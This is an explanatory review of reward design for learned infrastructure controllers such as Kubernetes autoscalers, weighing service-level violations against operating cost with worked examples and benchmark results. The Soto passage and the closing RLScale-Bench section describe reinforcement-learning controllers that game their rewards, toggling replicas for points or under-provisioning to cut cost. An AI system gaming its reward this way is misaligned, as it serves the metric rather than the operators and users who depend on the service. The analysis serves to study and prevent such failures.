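# Reward design for learned infrastructure controllers: service-level violations against operating cost

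## Learned controllers and service-level objectives

An online service runs on machines that cost money by the hour, and its number of users changes from minute to minute. A controller is a program that repeatedly sets a running system's capacity or limits, such as how many servers to run, how many requests to let in, or how hard to run the cooling. Most controllers in production follow a fixed formula that engineers tune by hand. A learned controller instead learns its decision rule, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) observe in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that production systems have hardly adopted learned controllers, despite over a decade of research.

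A learned controller should run no more capacity than the traffic needs, because an idle machine costs about as much as a busy one. It should also keep the service as fast and as available as the operator has promised, which requires more capacity. The reward has to combine both goals in a single number.

### One autoscaler and its delays

An autoscaler is a controller that matches computing capacity to demand. *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (Garí, Monge and colleagues, 2020) defines horizontal scaling as changing the number of machines and vertical scaling as changing the size of each one. The autoscalers discussed here mostly scale horizontally, by adding and removing running copies of a service, called replicas.

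The simulated autoscaler in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example. Every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, it reads six numbers: CPU utilisation, memory use, request rate, error rate, the current replica count, and the latency (response time) that 95% of requests stay below. It then chooses among five actions, from removing two replicas to adding two, and must keep the count between 1 and 10. The simulator charges for the replicas and checks whether latency has passed 500 ms or the error rate has passed 5%.

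On a real cluster, a scaling action takes effect only after a delay. The monitoring system has to collect the measurement, the controller has to read it, the platform has to create the replica, and the replica has to load its software before it can answer a request. *InferScale* (Huang, 2026) timed this process for an image-recognition model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A new replica took about 21 seconds to start, and the whole loop took 60 to 90 seconds. In a separate experiment, with a 45-second startup, Huang raised the load from 20 to 120 requests per second. A reactive autoscaler, which responds only to load it has already measured, missed its 200 ms target in 60 of the burst's 61 seconds. Six permanent replicas met the target but sat idle whenever there was no burst.

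Some of the delay is deliberate. Autoscalers average their measurements over a time window to avoid reacting to every brief change in traffic, but this also makes them slow to notice a real spike, as *Flare* (2026) describes. Learning does not eliminate this delay. In *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices*, Saxena, Vipat and colleagues replayed a bursty hour of traffic against Autothrottle, a learned autoscaler that adjusts CPU allocations. The load shifted at minute 32. Autothrottle detected the change at minute 36, after enough responses had been late, and corrected for it at minute 38, but a queue had already built up. Violations continued until the traffic subsided.

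An autoscaler can allow for the startup delay by forecasting demand. The autoscaler in *Agar* (Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun, 2026) predicts what each service's request rate will be when a replica ordered now would finish starting, and orders replicas for that moment. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, and a replica costs money from the moment it is ordered, whether or not the predicted traffic arrives.

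### Other controllers with the same problem

The same control loop applies when the controller sets something other than the replica count. An admission controller sets how many requests a service accepts, rejecting some so that it can answer the rest in time. Task placement, or scheduling, assigns each job to a machine; DeepRM and Decima are well-known learned schedulers. In network slicing, a mobile operator divides one physical network among several virtual ones. The controller in *X-RIC* (2026) gives each slice a number of radio blocks and a share of computing time, each at a unit price, and must maintain the quality the operator agreed with the slice's tenant. In data-centre cooling, the controller sets the supply of cold air or water and must avoid overheating. Learned cooling control has reached at least one production site, where a controller trained on recorded data saved 14–21%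 of the energy, according to work cited in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

These actions differ in how quickly a mistake becomes visible and how easily the operator can reverse it. According to Khilji and colleagues, scaling takes seconds to minutes to show its effect, while placing or moving a service takes minutes to hours and is harder to reverse.

### Indicators, objectives, agreements

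The vocabulary for promises about service quality comes largely from Google's reliability engineers. In Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a service-level indicator (SLI) is a defined measurement of the service, such as latency or the share of requests that fail. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for an indicator, such as 99.9% of requests finishing in under 100 ms. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract that attaches consequences, usually payments, to missing the target. If no consequence is written down, the target is an SLO rather than an SLA.

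The percentages matter because averages hide slow requests. Google gives the example of a service that answers a typical request in about 50 ms but takes twenty times as long, about a second, for 5% of requests. If the other 95% all took 50 ms, the mean would be 97.5 ms, and the service would meet an objective of "average latency under 100 ms". Latency objectives therefore tend to target tail latency, most often p99, the response time that 99% of requests stay below.

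An error budget is the amount of failure an objective allows, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as 100% minus the objective. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% objective counted in minutes permits 43.2 minutes of violation. If the same objective is counted in requests, a service that receives 3 million requests over four weeks can fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that fails 1,500 uses half the budget. A half-hour outage at four in the morning uses about 70% of the budget in minutes but perhaps hardly any of the budget in requests.

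Google argues that each extra nine of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) costs more than the last and benefits users less, since their own connections also fail. A controller is therefore meant to use its budget of allowed violations. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as keeping the average number of replicas as low as possible while the violation rate over the whole period stays within the budget. The violation rate is the share of requests or minutes that missed the target. Because the limit applies to the total, a controller can take risks while most of its budget remains, but not when the budget is nearly exhausted.

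### The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler

The baseline that learned autoscalers have to beat is the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA), which comes with Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running replicated services. (A pod is, for present purposes, a replica.) Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its rule:

desired replicas = ⌈ current replicas × current value ÷ target value ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and the value is typically average CPU utilisation. Suppose 4 replicas run at 90% CPU and the target is 70%. Then 4 × 90 ÷ 70 = 5.14, which the HPA rounds up to 6 replicas. The same work spread over 6 replicas lowers utilisation to 60%. The formula again gives 6, so the replica count stays there.

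By default the HPA repeats this calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the measured value is within 10% of the target (63% to 77% for a 70% target). When CPU use would call for more replicas, it counts those still starting up as if they carried no load, which limits a second increase while the first is taking effect. It adds replicas at once but never drops below the highest count it calculated in the past five minutes, so even this simple rule errs on the side of too much capacity.

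The usual CPU version of the formula does not include latency, so the operator has to pick a utilisation target at which the objective happens to hold. A target that suits one pattern of traffic may fail on another. Liu and colleagues ran the HPA with a single fixed target and a 5% limit on violations, and measured 1.94% violations on regular traffic and 9.72% on bursty traffic. Relying on CPU can also lead the HPA to scale the wrong service. In a case from Deshpande and colleagues, front-end servers used CPU while waiting on a slow back-end service. The HPA scaled the front end to about 18 replicas but added only one to the back end, where the bottleneck was, and the 95th-percentile latency climbed to about 6 seconds.

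### Why latency climbs near full load

A 70% target can look wasteful, since it leaves nearly a third of the CPU idle. Queueing theory explains why operators accept it. For a single server whose requests arrive at random and need random amounts of work, the standard formula is

mean response time = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

where the service rate is the number of requests per second that the server can finish and the arrival rate is the number that come in. Take a server with a capacity of 100 requests per second. With almost no traffic a request takes 10 ms. At 80 requests per second the mean is 1/20 of a second, or 50 ms; at 90 it is 100 ms; at 95 it is 200 ms. The last step added under 6% to the load and doubled the wait. At 70 requests per second, by comparison, the mean is 33 ms, and there is room for a surge before the steep part of the curve.

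Saxena and colleagues model the response time at each service as exponentially distributed, so p99 is about 4.6 times the mean. That puts p99 at 230 ms at a load of 80 requests per second, 460 ms at 90, and 920 ms at 95. An objective of p99 under 500 ms would hold at 90 but fail badly at 95.

The formula no longer applies above 100 requests per second, because the queue keeps growing. If 110 requests arrive each second and the server finishes 100, then after a minute 600 are waiting, and a new request waits about six seconds before the server starts on it. Huang's autoscaler loop also took about a minute to deliver a new replica.

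Real services show the same curve. Saxena and colleagues held the resources of a benchmark social-network application fixed and varied the rate of one type of request. Going from 500 to 600 requests per second raised p99 from 77 to 130 ms, and going from 700 to 800 raised it tenfold. The turning point was near 700 requests per second when that request type ran alone, and at 400 when two others ran beside it. Other programs on the same machines could raise p99 as much as extra traffic did, and an autoscaler that monitors only the request rate would miss their effect. At a steady 600 requests per second, raising the background CPU load from 40% to 60% increased p99 from 62 to 331 ms.

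### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes a control problem as a Markov decision process. The state describes the system at a given moment; in Zhang and colleagues' autoscaler, it consists of the six measurements. An action is a choice open to the controller, such as adding one replica. After each action, the system moves to a new state, partly by chance because traffic is unpredictable, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the step. For an autoscaler, the reward is normally negative, combining a charge for the replicas with a penalty if the service missed its objective. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and it is the part that training changes.

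Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return adds up the rewards from now on, giving later ones less weight:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Expected" means averaged over all possible random outcomes. This matters because the average can look good even when there are rare bad hours.

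The discount factor γ determines how much incentive the controller has to act early. If the controller adds a replica that takes 90 seconds to become useful, and each step lasts 15 seconds, the charge for the replica falls in the first step and the benefit in the seventh. With γ = 0.99, the benefit keeps 94% of its weight. With γ = 0.5, it keeps under 2%, so a controller trained that way would have almost no incentive to prepare for a burst.

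The six numbers in Zhang and colleagues' state include no separate entry for replicas that are still starting or for other programs on the same machines. A policy can respond to these only through their effects on the measurements it does receive, and those effects may appear late.

### Spare capacity and shortage

Dehigama, Jesalpura and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Strict SLOs with Low Cost under Fine-Grained Load Fluctuations*, measured how running fewer copies of a service affects latency violations, using a stretch of real Twitter traffic. Averaged over a minute, the load stayed within about 7% of its mean, but from one second to the next it deviated by as much as 50%. Eleven copies of their test service were enough for the average load, but they ran at 90% CPU and 40% of requests missed the latency target. With sixteen copies, violations almost disappeared and CPU utilisation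 fell to 60%.

The same team then tuned the HPA once for cost and once for an objective that 99% of requests finish within 140 ms. When it was tuned for cost, the test load cost 9.2 cents to run and 3.5% of requests missed the 140 ms target, well over the 1% allowed. Tuning for the objective raised the cost by about 9%, to 10.0 cents, and cut violations twelvefold, to 0.29% of requests.

The two kinds of cost also differ in when they occur and how precisely they are known. Spare capacity costs a little all the time, and the cloud provider charges an exact amount for it. A shortage may last only a few minutes in a month, but during it the queue grows and nearly every request can run late. The operator then pays refunds under an SLA or loses customers, which usually costs far more than the idle replicas would have. The operator has no exact price for a late response in advance, so the person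 who writes the reward has to choose one.

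## How a reward sets the price of a violation

The simplest reward for an autoscaler adds a charge for replicas to a charge for violations and puts a minus sign in front:

reward = −(c × replicas + λ × violation)

Here c is the cost of running one replica for one step, and "violation" is 1 if the service missed its target in that step and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight λ (lambda) acts as the price of a violation, because a controller that maximises this reward avoids a violation only when the extra replicas needed cost less than λ.

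Only the ratio of λ to c affects which policy is best, since doubling both doubles every reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. With c = 0.01 and λ = 1, the penalty for one violation equals the operating cost of 100 replicas for one step. This penalty can be far too lenient for a 99.9% objective, even though it sounds severe.

### The c/λ rule

Suppose traffic is steady and the controller holds each replica count long enough for the service to settle. Write p(n) for the probability that a step is a violation when n replicas are running. The average cost per step is then c × n + λ × p(n). Going from n replicas to n − 1 saves c and adds λ × (p(n − 1) − p(n)), so it raises the reward whenever

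p(n − 1) − p(n) < c ÷ λ

The controller should therefore remove a replica whenever doing so adds less than c/λ to the violation probability p. This rule depends only on how much p changes from one replica count to the next, but the error budget limits the level of p, so a controller can follow the rule exactly and still exceed its budget many times over.

Take an invented service with c = 0.01 and an error budget of 0.1%:

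| Replicas | Violation probability | Cost per step at λ = 1 | Cost per step at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0.0700 | 0.4300 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.0460 | 0.1000 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.0505 | 0.0550 |
| 6 | 0.004% | 0.0600 | 0.0604 |

At λ = 1, c/λ is 1%, so removing a replica increases the reward only if it adds less than 1 percentage point of violations. Going from 6 replicas to 5 adds 0.046 points and going from 5 to 4 adds 0.55, but going from 4 to 3 would add 3.4. The optimum is therefore 4 replicas, where 0.6% of steps are violations, six times the budget. A better learning algorithm would not help, because 4 replicas maximizes the reward as the designer wrote it.

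If each step lasts 15 seconds, a day has 5,760 steps. With 4 replicas, the service misses its target in about 35 steps a day, but the budget allows fewer than 6. A fifth replica would prevent about 31.7 of those violations but subtract 57.6 from the day's reward. It is worth adding only if the penalty per violation is more than 57.6 ÷ 31.7, or about 1.82.

The same calculation for the sixth replica gives 21.7. The controller therefore runs 5 replicas for any penalty weight λ between about 1.82 and 21.7, which uses half the violation budget. Raising λ from 1 to 2 changes the number of replicas, but raising it from 2 to 20 does not. Above 21.7, the controller runs at least 6 replicas, and its violation rate is 25 times lower than the budget permits.

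The designer thus needs only the right order of magnitude for λ, but even that requires some knowledge of p. At 5 replicas the invented service misses its target about three times a day, so an engineer would need weeks of steady traffic to estimate that rate well. Where measurements exist, a designer can derive the reward from them. *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026) does this for a controller that sets processor frequencies. For each microservice and load level, its reward peaks at the lowest-power setting that met the latency requirement in past measurements. The reward drops sharply if latency misses the requirement and falls gently if the frequencies are higher than necessary.

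A λ that suits one pattern of traffic may fail on another. If demand grew so that every row of the table moved up by exactly one replica, the old λ would still work, and the controller would run 6 replicas instead of 5. Burstier traffic also changes how much each extra replica reduces the violation probability. Suppose the probabilities become 2.5% at 4 replicas, 0.4% at 5, 0.08% at 6 and 0.02% at 7. The service now needs 6 replicas to stay within 0.1%, and only a λ between about 3.1 and 16.7 leads to exactly 6. At λ = 2, which was adequate before, the controller stops at 5 replicas and a violation rate of 0.4%. If the 0.1% budget applies to a whole month, the service can still meet it, but only if the bursty traffic fills less than a seventh of the month.

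As a service grows, λ also has to increase to stop replica removals in time. With 50 replicas, each one is 2% of the capacity, so a single removal barely changes p and looks harmless.

### Shortage cost and idle cost

Inventory theory had a similar rule long before cloud computing. In the newsvendor problem, a seller decides how many newspapers to stock before knowing the day's demand. Each copy the seller is short costs u, and each unsold copy costs o. For an autoscaler, u is the cost of being one replica short and o is the cost of one idle replica.

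Consider adding one replica to the n that are already running. If demand exceeds n, the new replica prevents a shortage and saves u. Otherwise it sits idle and costs o. Adding it pays as long as

u × P(demand > n) > o × P(demand ≤ n)

The two sides are equal when P(demand ≤ n) = u/(u + o), so the best capacity is the smallest n that covers demand with at least that probability.

If an engineer treats a shortage as five times as bad as an idle replica, the service has enough capacity in 83% of periods and runs short in one out of six. A ratio of 10:1 raises the figure to 91%. Reaching 99% takes a ratio of 99:1, and 99.9% takes 999:1. A ratio that looks like a strong preference for reliability can therefore be a hundred or more times too small to meet a normal service-level objective.

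The newsvendor's penalty grows with the number of missing replicas, while λ is the same for every violation. The two penalties still give similar results in the invented service if a step is a violation exactly when demand exceeds the replica count. The newsvendor rule selects 5 replicas when u/o is between about 166 and 1,999, and the fixed penalty does so when λ/c is between 182 and 2,174.

Flunkert, Rebjock and colleagues at Amazon built an autoscaling policy on this rule in *A simple and effective predictive resource scaling heuristic for large-scale cloud applications* (2020). Every hour, the policy forecasts the probability distribution of demand over the next two days. It then picks the capacity that covers demand with a chosen probability α, and orders new servers early enough to allow for the average startup delay. Here α takes the place of u/(u + o), so the application's owner can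 set a service level directly without putting a price on a shortage. Similar heuristics scaled more than 40,000 of Amazon's internal server groups. In a simulation of 1,000 such groups, the policy had a higher median loss than keeping the past day's or week's peak capacity, but its worst losses were smaller.

The basic rule treats each period separately, although in practice capacity carries over. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (2026) extends the rule to a series of reviews. The rule still sets a target level that depends on the idle and shortage costs. If capacity is below the target, the operator adds enough to reach it, or as much as the deployment limit allows, and otherwise adds nothing. The operator in this model sees only the workload that the system served, so when capacity runs out, the operator knows that demand was at least that high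 but not how much higher.

### What published rewards leave cheap

Published rewards change both halves of the basic formula. The controller is not penalized for anything a formula leaves out, so each change leaves some kind of failure or waste with little or no penalty.

The all-or-nothing penalty is closest to the basic form. In *Reclaimer*, Fettes, Karanth and colleagues (2023) trained a controller that divides CPU cores among microservices, the small programs that together make up an application. Every second, the controller receives a reward of −1 if 99th-percentile (p99) latency is over the limit. Otherwise it receives α times the share of cores it left unallocated, where α is a weight the designer chooses. With a limit of 500 ms, the controller receives the same −1 for a p99 of 501 ms as for a p99 of ten seconds.

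Depth still matters indirectly, because a longer queue takes longer to clear. In a demonstration by Fettes and colleagues, services that had run for ten seconds with too few cores needed another 15 seconds at full allocation to recover. Their reward function would give a reward of −1 for each late second. Their discount factor of 0.9 per second weakens this effect, since a penalty 15 seconds away keeps 21% of its weight.

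They tried α = 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept 1, which avoided violations on both of their test applications. A larger α raises the risk of violation that the controller accepts, but less than proportionally, because a second in violation also loses the reward for saved cores. If the controller is using 30% of the cores and α = 0.1, giving up one more percentage point of cores raises the expected reward only if it adds less than 0.09 percentage points to the probability of a violation. With α = 10 the threshold is 1.25 points, so a hundredfold increase in α raises the threshold only about 13 times.

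All-or-nothing penalties are still in use. *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) gives its autoscaler a weighted reward for CPU utilisation and subtracts a weighted penalty when response time exceeds the limit. The autoscaler's violation rate was 11.81%, lower than that of the other methods tested but more than a hundred times what a 99.9% objective would allow.

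A penalty can also grow with the depth of the violation. In *RAPID*, Penney, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a controller that shares a server between a high-priority service and background jobs. During a violation, its reward is the negative of the ratio of latency to target, with a floor of −2.5. They argue that every severe violation calls for throttling the background jobs as far as possible, and that clipping the penalty makes the learning signal less noisy. Both reasons are sensible, but the controller then receives the same penalty for latency at 25 times the target as at 2.5 times. It also receives a smaller penalty for one step of total collapse (−2.5) than for two steps at 1.5 times the target (−3 in total).

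Penney and colleagues evaluate the controller with a metric that has no such clip. It counts the percentage by which latency exceeds the target, so a step at ten times the target counts six times as much as a step at 2.5 times (900% against 150%), while the training reward is the same for both. Training also gives little weight to the queue that a collapse leaves behind, because with a discount factor of 0.8 and steps of 0.2 seconds, a penalty five seconds later keeps about 0.4% of its weight.

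*SAIR* (2026), an autoscaler for machine-learning pipelines in which a language model proposes the actions, uses a penalty of the opposite shape. Once latency passes the target, the penalty is the square of the ratio of latency to target, minus 1. The penalty is 3 at twice the target and 99 at ten times the target, but only 0.02 when latency is 1% over. Under a latency SLO, a request that is 1% late counts the same as any other late request, so a service could stay just above its limit all day, fail its objective completely and lose very little reward.

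A reward can also use two latency thresholds. *Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) gives latency a score of 1 up to 20 ms. The score declines to 0.5 at 50 ms, drops to 0 just beyond that, and then keeps falling to a floor of −1, which it reaches at 250 ms if the formula takes latency in seconds. Latency has a weight of 0.55 in the total reward, against 0.25 for CPU efficiency, 0.12 for successful requests and 0.08 for stability. Because the formula uses average latency, it can leave a small share of very slow requests unpenalized. If 99% of requests take 10 ms and 1% take a full second, the average is 19.9 ms and the latency score is still 1.

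The CPU term also penalises spare capacity only lightly. The controller chooses a utilisation target of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% for an HPA, and it earns the term's full reward if utilisation ends up within 10 points of that target. Hitting 30% earns as much as hitting 90%, although it takes about three times as many replicas. Shaikh and colleagues designed the term this way to keep their controller from working against the HPA. They also checked the weights by changing each one by 50% and recomputing the rewards of runs they had already recorded, and the ranking of the controllers did not change. They did not retrain the controllers, so this check gives little evidence of how a controller trained with different weights would behave.

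How a reward penalizes capacity can also distort the trade-off between violations and operating cost. *Designing, Developing, and Validating Network Intelligence for Scaling in Service-Based Architectures* (Soto, Camelo and colleagues, 2024) defines three rewards for the same scaling task. One of them subtracts a penalty when the controller adds a replica, restores the same amount when the controller removes it, and applies no penalty in between. Without discounting, the two terms cancel, however long the replica ran. With a discount factor γ, the restored amount is worth less the later it comes, and the scheme is equivalent to a penalty of (1 − γ) times the resource weight for each step the replica runs.

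This lets us translate their three weight profiles into the c/λ rule, using γ = 0.99 and the violation probabilities of the invented service. Equal weights on violations and replicas give c/λ = 1%, which leads to 4 replicas, six times over budget. Weights of 0.01 on violations and 0.99 on replicas give 99%, so the controller removes replicas almost regardless of the consequences. The reverse weights give about 0.01% and at least 6 replicas, so none of the three profiles leads to 5.

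Another of Soto and colleagues' rewards gives one point when adding a replica brings latency back below the limit or when removing one leaves latency below it, and nothing otherwise. A controller therefore earns nothing while it stays at the right replica count, but it can earn a point every two steps by repeatedly removing a necessary replica and putting it back, causing a violation each time. Soto and colleagues observe that all three of their rewards seem logical, but that not all of them gave good results.

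A contract can set the price of a violation. *ReLeaSER* (Handaoui, Dartois and colleagues, 2020) trains a controller for a cloud provider that resells its unused capacity. The controller sets a safety margin, the share of capacity that the provider holds back in case its own customers suddenly need it. The reward is the day's resale income minus a refund, which is a percentage of that income. The first 15 minutes of violation in a day incur no refund. The refund is then 10% for up to two hours, 15% for up to twelve hours and 30% beyond that.

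Under this schedule the penalty can never exceed the saving, because a host that is in violation all day still keeps 70% of its income. Once violations pass fifteen minutes in a day, the host loses a tenth of that day's income, but it loses nothing more until they pass two hours, so the reward gives no incentive to shorten violations between those two points. If a thinner margin lets the provider sell 12% more capacity and causes two hours of violations a day, the reward still rises slightly (1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008). The reward accurately reflects what the provider refunds but omits the harm to customers, such as having to restart big-data jobs after a violation, which Handaoui and colleagues note.

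Some designers respond to such gaps by adding more terms. The reward in *A Dynamic Vertical Scaling Strategy for Distributed Stream Processing Applications* (2026) has seven components, including a penalty for running close to the latency limit and a bonus for recovering from a violation, and the total stays between −6 and 2.5. The paper describes its coefficients as prioritizing the SLO without guaranteeing it. Because the seven terms overlap, the price of a violation can't be read off the formula, and finding it requires working out which policy earns the most reward.

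### Separating the reward from the learner

When a trained controller misses its target too often, the reward or the training may be at fault. Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026) separated these two causes in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* by building four simulated systems small enough to solve exactly.

In the smallest system, devices send one task per step, and the controller places it on one of two nearby servers or in a distant cloud. Critical tasks have a limit of 50 ms and analytics tasks a limit of 90 ms. A server with an empty queue answers in 30 ms, and each waiting task adds 15 ms, so a critical task can have at most one task ahead of it and an analytics task at most four. The cloud is too slow for both, but sending an analytics task there keeps a place free on a nearby server for a critical task. The operator counts a missed limit as 10 for a critical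 task and 2 for an analytics task.

The queue lengths, task types and time steps combine into 32,400 possible states. Dynamic programming starts at the last of the 200 steps, finds the best action in every state, and works backwards, using the values computed for the following step. Golla and colleagues ran this calculation with the operator's costs to find the true optimum, then with each reward to find the policy that a perfect learner of that reward would reach. If that policy costs the operator more than the true optimum, the extra cost comes from the reward. If a trained agent does worse than the perfect learner of the same reward, the shortfall comes from learning.

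The rewards they examined include a bonus for success, as several published rewards do. If meeting the limit adds 1 to the reward and missing it subtracts 10, the two outcomes differ by 11. The bonus adds to every penalty, so penalties of 10 for a critical task and 2 for an analytics task act as 11 and 3. A critical task then counts 3.7 times as much as an analytics task, instead of the 5 times the operator wanted. In the invented autoscaler, a bonus of 1 for every step without a violation likewise raises the effective λ from 1 to 2 and moves the optimum from 4 replicas to 5.

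The correction is to choose penalties whose ratio is right after the bonus is added. Golla and colleagues keep the average penalty at 6 and get penalties of 10.67 and 1.33. With the bonus, these act as 11.67 and 2.33, a ratio of 5. Dropping the bonus and using the operator's weights directly gives the same ranking of policies.

A class-blind reward subtracts 6 for a missed task of either type. Even with a perfect learner, it led to costs 65% to 118% above the optimum across the four systems. Using the operator's weights without correcting for the bonus led to costs 1% to 10.4% above the optimum, while the corrected penalties came within 0.13%. The error without the correction grows when one class matters much more than the other. At a ratio of 50:1 in the smallest system, it reached 27%, compared with 1% for the corrected penalties.

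In the smallest system, the class-blind policy cost nearly twice as much as the optimum, although its overall miss rate was lower (5.1% against 8.9%). It missed 10.2% of critical tasks and no analytics tasks, while the optimum missed 2.1% of critical tasks and 15.8% of analytics tasks. An operator who monitored only the overall violation rate would have preferred the class-blind policy.

Agents trained on a correct reward can still fall well short of the optimum. Golla and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the corrected penalties, the agents ended 9% above the optimum in the smallest system. In the larger systems, they ended 41% to 76% above it with either set of per-class penalties. The correction made no statistically significant difference to the trained agents, because its benefit was small compared with the variation between training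 runs. In the largest system, neither ten times more training nor adjusting the penalties during training closed the gap. An agent that learned the corrected reward perfectly would have ended about 0.1% above the optimum there, but the trained agents averaged 68% above it. Most of the excess came from critical tasks, which the agents missed 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% at the optimum.

The exact method works only for systems of up to four or five nearby servers, and all four systems are synthetic. Golla and colleagues suggest testing a reward on a reduced model before training on the full system. Solving their largest model took about a quarter of a second, while training one agent on it took more than a minute.

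## Why cost-saving controllers under-provision

A controller that runs too few replicas looks successful when judged only by operating cost. Suppose a learned autoscaler costs half as much to run as the rule it replaced but misses its service-level objective. The reward may penalize violations so lightly that under-provisioning is the best policy. Training may have failed to find the policy that maximizes the reward. Or the reward's violation metric may omit some of the harm to users. The remedies are, respectively, to raise the penalty weight, fix the learner, and change the metric.

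Two comparisons help find the cause. The first is between the learned controller and simple alternatives, such as an HPA or a fixed number of replicas, all scored with the controller's training reward on its training traffic. If an alternative scores higher, the controller has not learned to maximize its reward. The second is between the violations counted in the reward and the failures users experienced. If the controller scores well but the reward's count exceeds the violation budget, the penalty for violations is too small. If the count is within budget but users still experience too many failures, the reward is not counting some of those failures.

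### Violations that cost too little

In the invented service, λ = 1 led to 4 replicas and six times the permitted violations. Published weights that look strict can be just as lenient. Khilji and colleagues report that Rossi and colleagues' 2019 autoscaler, a widely cited learned controller, gives SLA compliance a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09 and churn (how often the controller changes the configuration) 0.01. If the resource term rises from 0 to 1 over ten replicas, each replica adds 0.009 to the weighted penalty, so c/λ is 1% and the invented service again stops at 4 replicas.

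FIRM, a resource manager for microservices from 2020, has no separate price for a violation. *CPU-Limits kill Performance* (2025) gives its reward as

α × (latency target ÷ latency) + (1 − α) × (CPU use ÷ CPU limit)

This formula adds no extra penalty when latency crosses the target. Suppose a tighter CPU limit raises the second ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 and pushes latency from 90% of the target to 120%. The first ratio drops from 1.11 to 0.83. Unless α is above about 0.59, the reward goes up even though the service now misses its target. Extreme latency also adds little further penalty, because the first term can never fall below zero. The formula can cause waste too, because the first term is ten times as large when latency is a tenth of the target as when it is exactly on target.

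The best evidence on the effect of low violation penalties would come from training the same controller with several weights and reporting the violation rate for each, but few studies do this. Fettes and colleagues did not report the violation rate for each weight they tried, and Shaikh and colleagues rescored finished runs with different weights instead of retraining. Khilji and colleagues also rescored finished runs, varying the weight that Rossi's cost function gives to configuration changes. The learned autoscaler had changed its configuration about 1,500 times per test window, compared with 56 times for a simple threshold rule, but this hardly affected the score at a weight of 0.01. Raising the weight to 0.30 widened the threshold rule's lead from 99 to 487 cost units, though a controller trained with that weight might have behaved differently.

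Golla and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the best policy for each reward exactly. In their smallest system, they varied how much worse it is to miss a critical task than an analytics task, and kept the average penalty at 6. A reward that ignores task class is optimal when both misses matter equally. At a ratio of 2:1, the best policy for that reward puts the operator's cost 17% above the optimum. The gap grows to 95% at 5:1 and 589% at 50:1. These percentages do not carry over to autoscaling, because their controller rations places on nearby servers and does not buy replicas. But an autoscaler that learned its reward perfectly would also accept violations that the reward penalizes too lightly.

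The opposite mistake is to penalize waste too lightly. *K8S Power Irrigation* used past measurements to compare several weights on wasted processor frequency. With the smaller weights, the reward was nearly flat once latency met the requirement, so a controller had little reason to slow the processor down.

Khilji and colleagues regard an SLO as a condition the system must meet, and call it a category error to make it one term in a weighted sum. Their objection seems too strong as a claim about what a weighted sum can achieve, since a well-chosen λ gives the right number of replicas in the invented service, at least until the traffic changes.

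### RLScale-Bench: learners that fail their own reward

Zhang and colleagues built RLScale-Bench to compare six standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on their simulated autoscaler under equal conditions. PPO, DQN and A2C choose directly among the five actions. SAC, TD3 and DDPG output a number between −1 and 1, which the simulator converts into one of those actions. The reward uses c = 0.01 and λ = 1, as in the invented service.

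Each algorithm trained for 50,000 steps, about 208 simulated hours, on "variable" traffic, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests per minute. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. They then ran each controller, without further training, on six workloads for a stated 240 steps each:

- constant: about 100 requests per minute
- periodic: a ten-minute wave between 50 and 200
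- variable: the random walk from training
- bursty: random spikes, within a range of 50 to 300
- ramp: a steady climb from 50 to 250
- flash: a sudden jump from 80 to 240 and back

The paper compares the algorithms with a random controller and with an HPA with a 70% CPU target. It calls this HPA calibrated because its target, replica limits and decision interval match realistic production settings. The table gives each controller's mean violations per run and its range of costs across the workloads, with cost expressed as a multiple of DDPG's.

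| Controller | Cost (DDPG = 1) | Constant | Periodic | Variable | Bursty | Ramp | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 1.9–3.0 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 2.7–3.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 13.7 | 0 | 19.1 |
| DQN | 2.6–3.5 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 31.2 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 32.5 |
| A2C | 2.9–3.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 0.2 | 23.3 |
| SAC | 3.3–3.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 18.9 |
| TD3 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 452.1 | 475.2 | 75.0 | 593.2 | 180.0 |
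| DDPG | 1 | 0.9 | 753.5 | 791.9 | 125.0 | 988.6 | 300.0 |
| Random | 5.4 | 0.1 | 152.3 | 115.7 | 33.4 | 216.2 | 68.8 |

The absolute numbers do not fit the stated set-up. Zhang and colleagues define the violation count as the number of steps in violation, but they report a count of 989 for a run of 240 steps. One replica at $0.01 per step should cost $2.40 per run, but they report $0.0011. Ratios between controllers look more reliable than any single figure. The HPA costs 1.9 to 3.0 times as much as DDPG, which fits the reported averages of 2.0 to 3.0 replicas for the HPA and one for DDPG.

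DDPG settled on one replica in every seed. It had the lowest cost on every workload, but 300 to 989 violations on four of the six. Zhang and colleagues exclude DDPG because of these violations in their main finding, that the HPA is cheapest on all six workloads. From the costs alone, DDPG might seem to have found a loophole in the reward.

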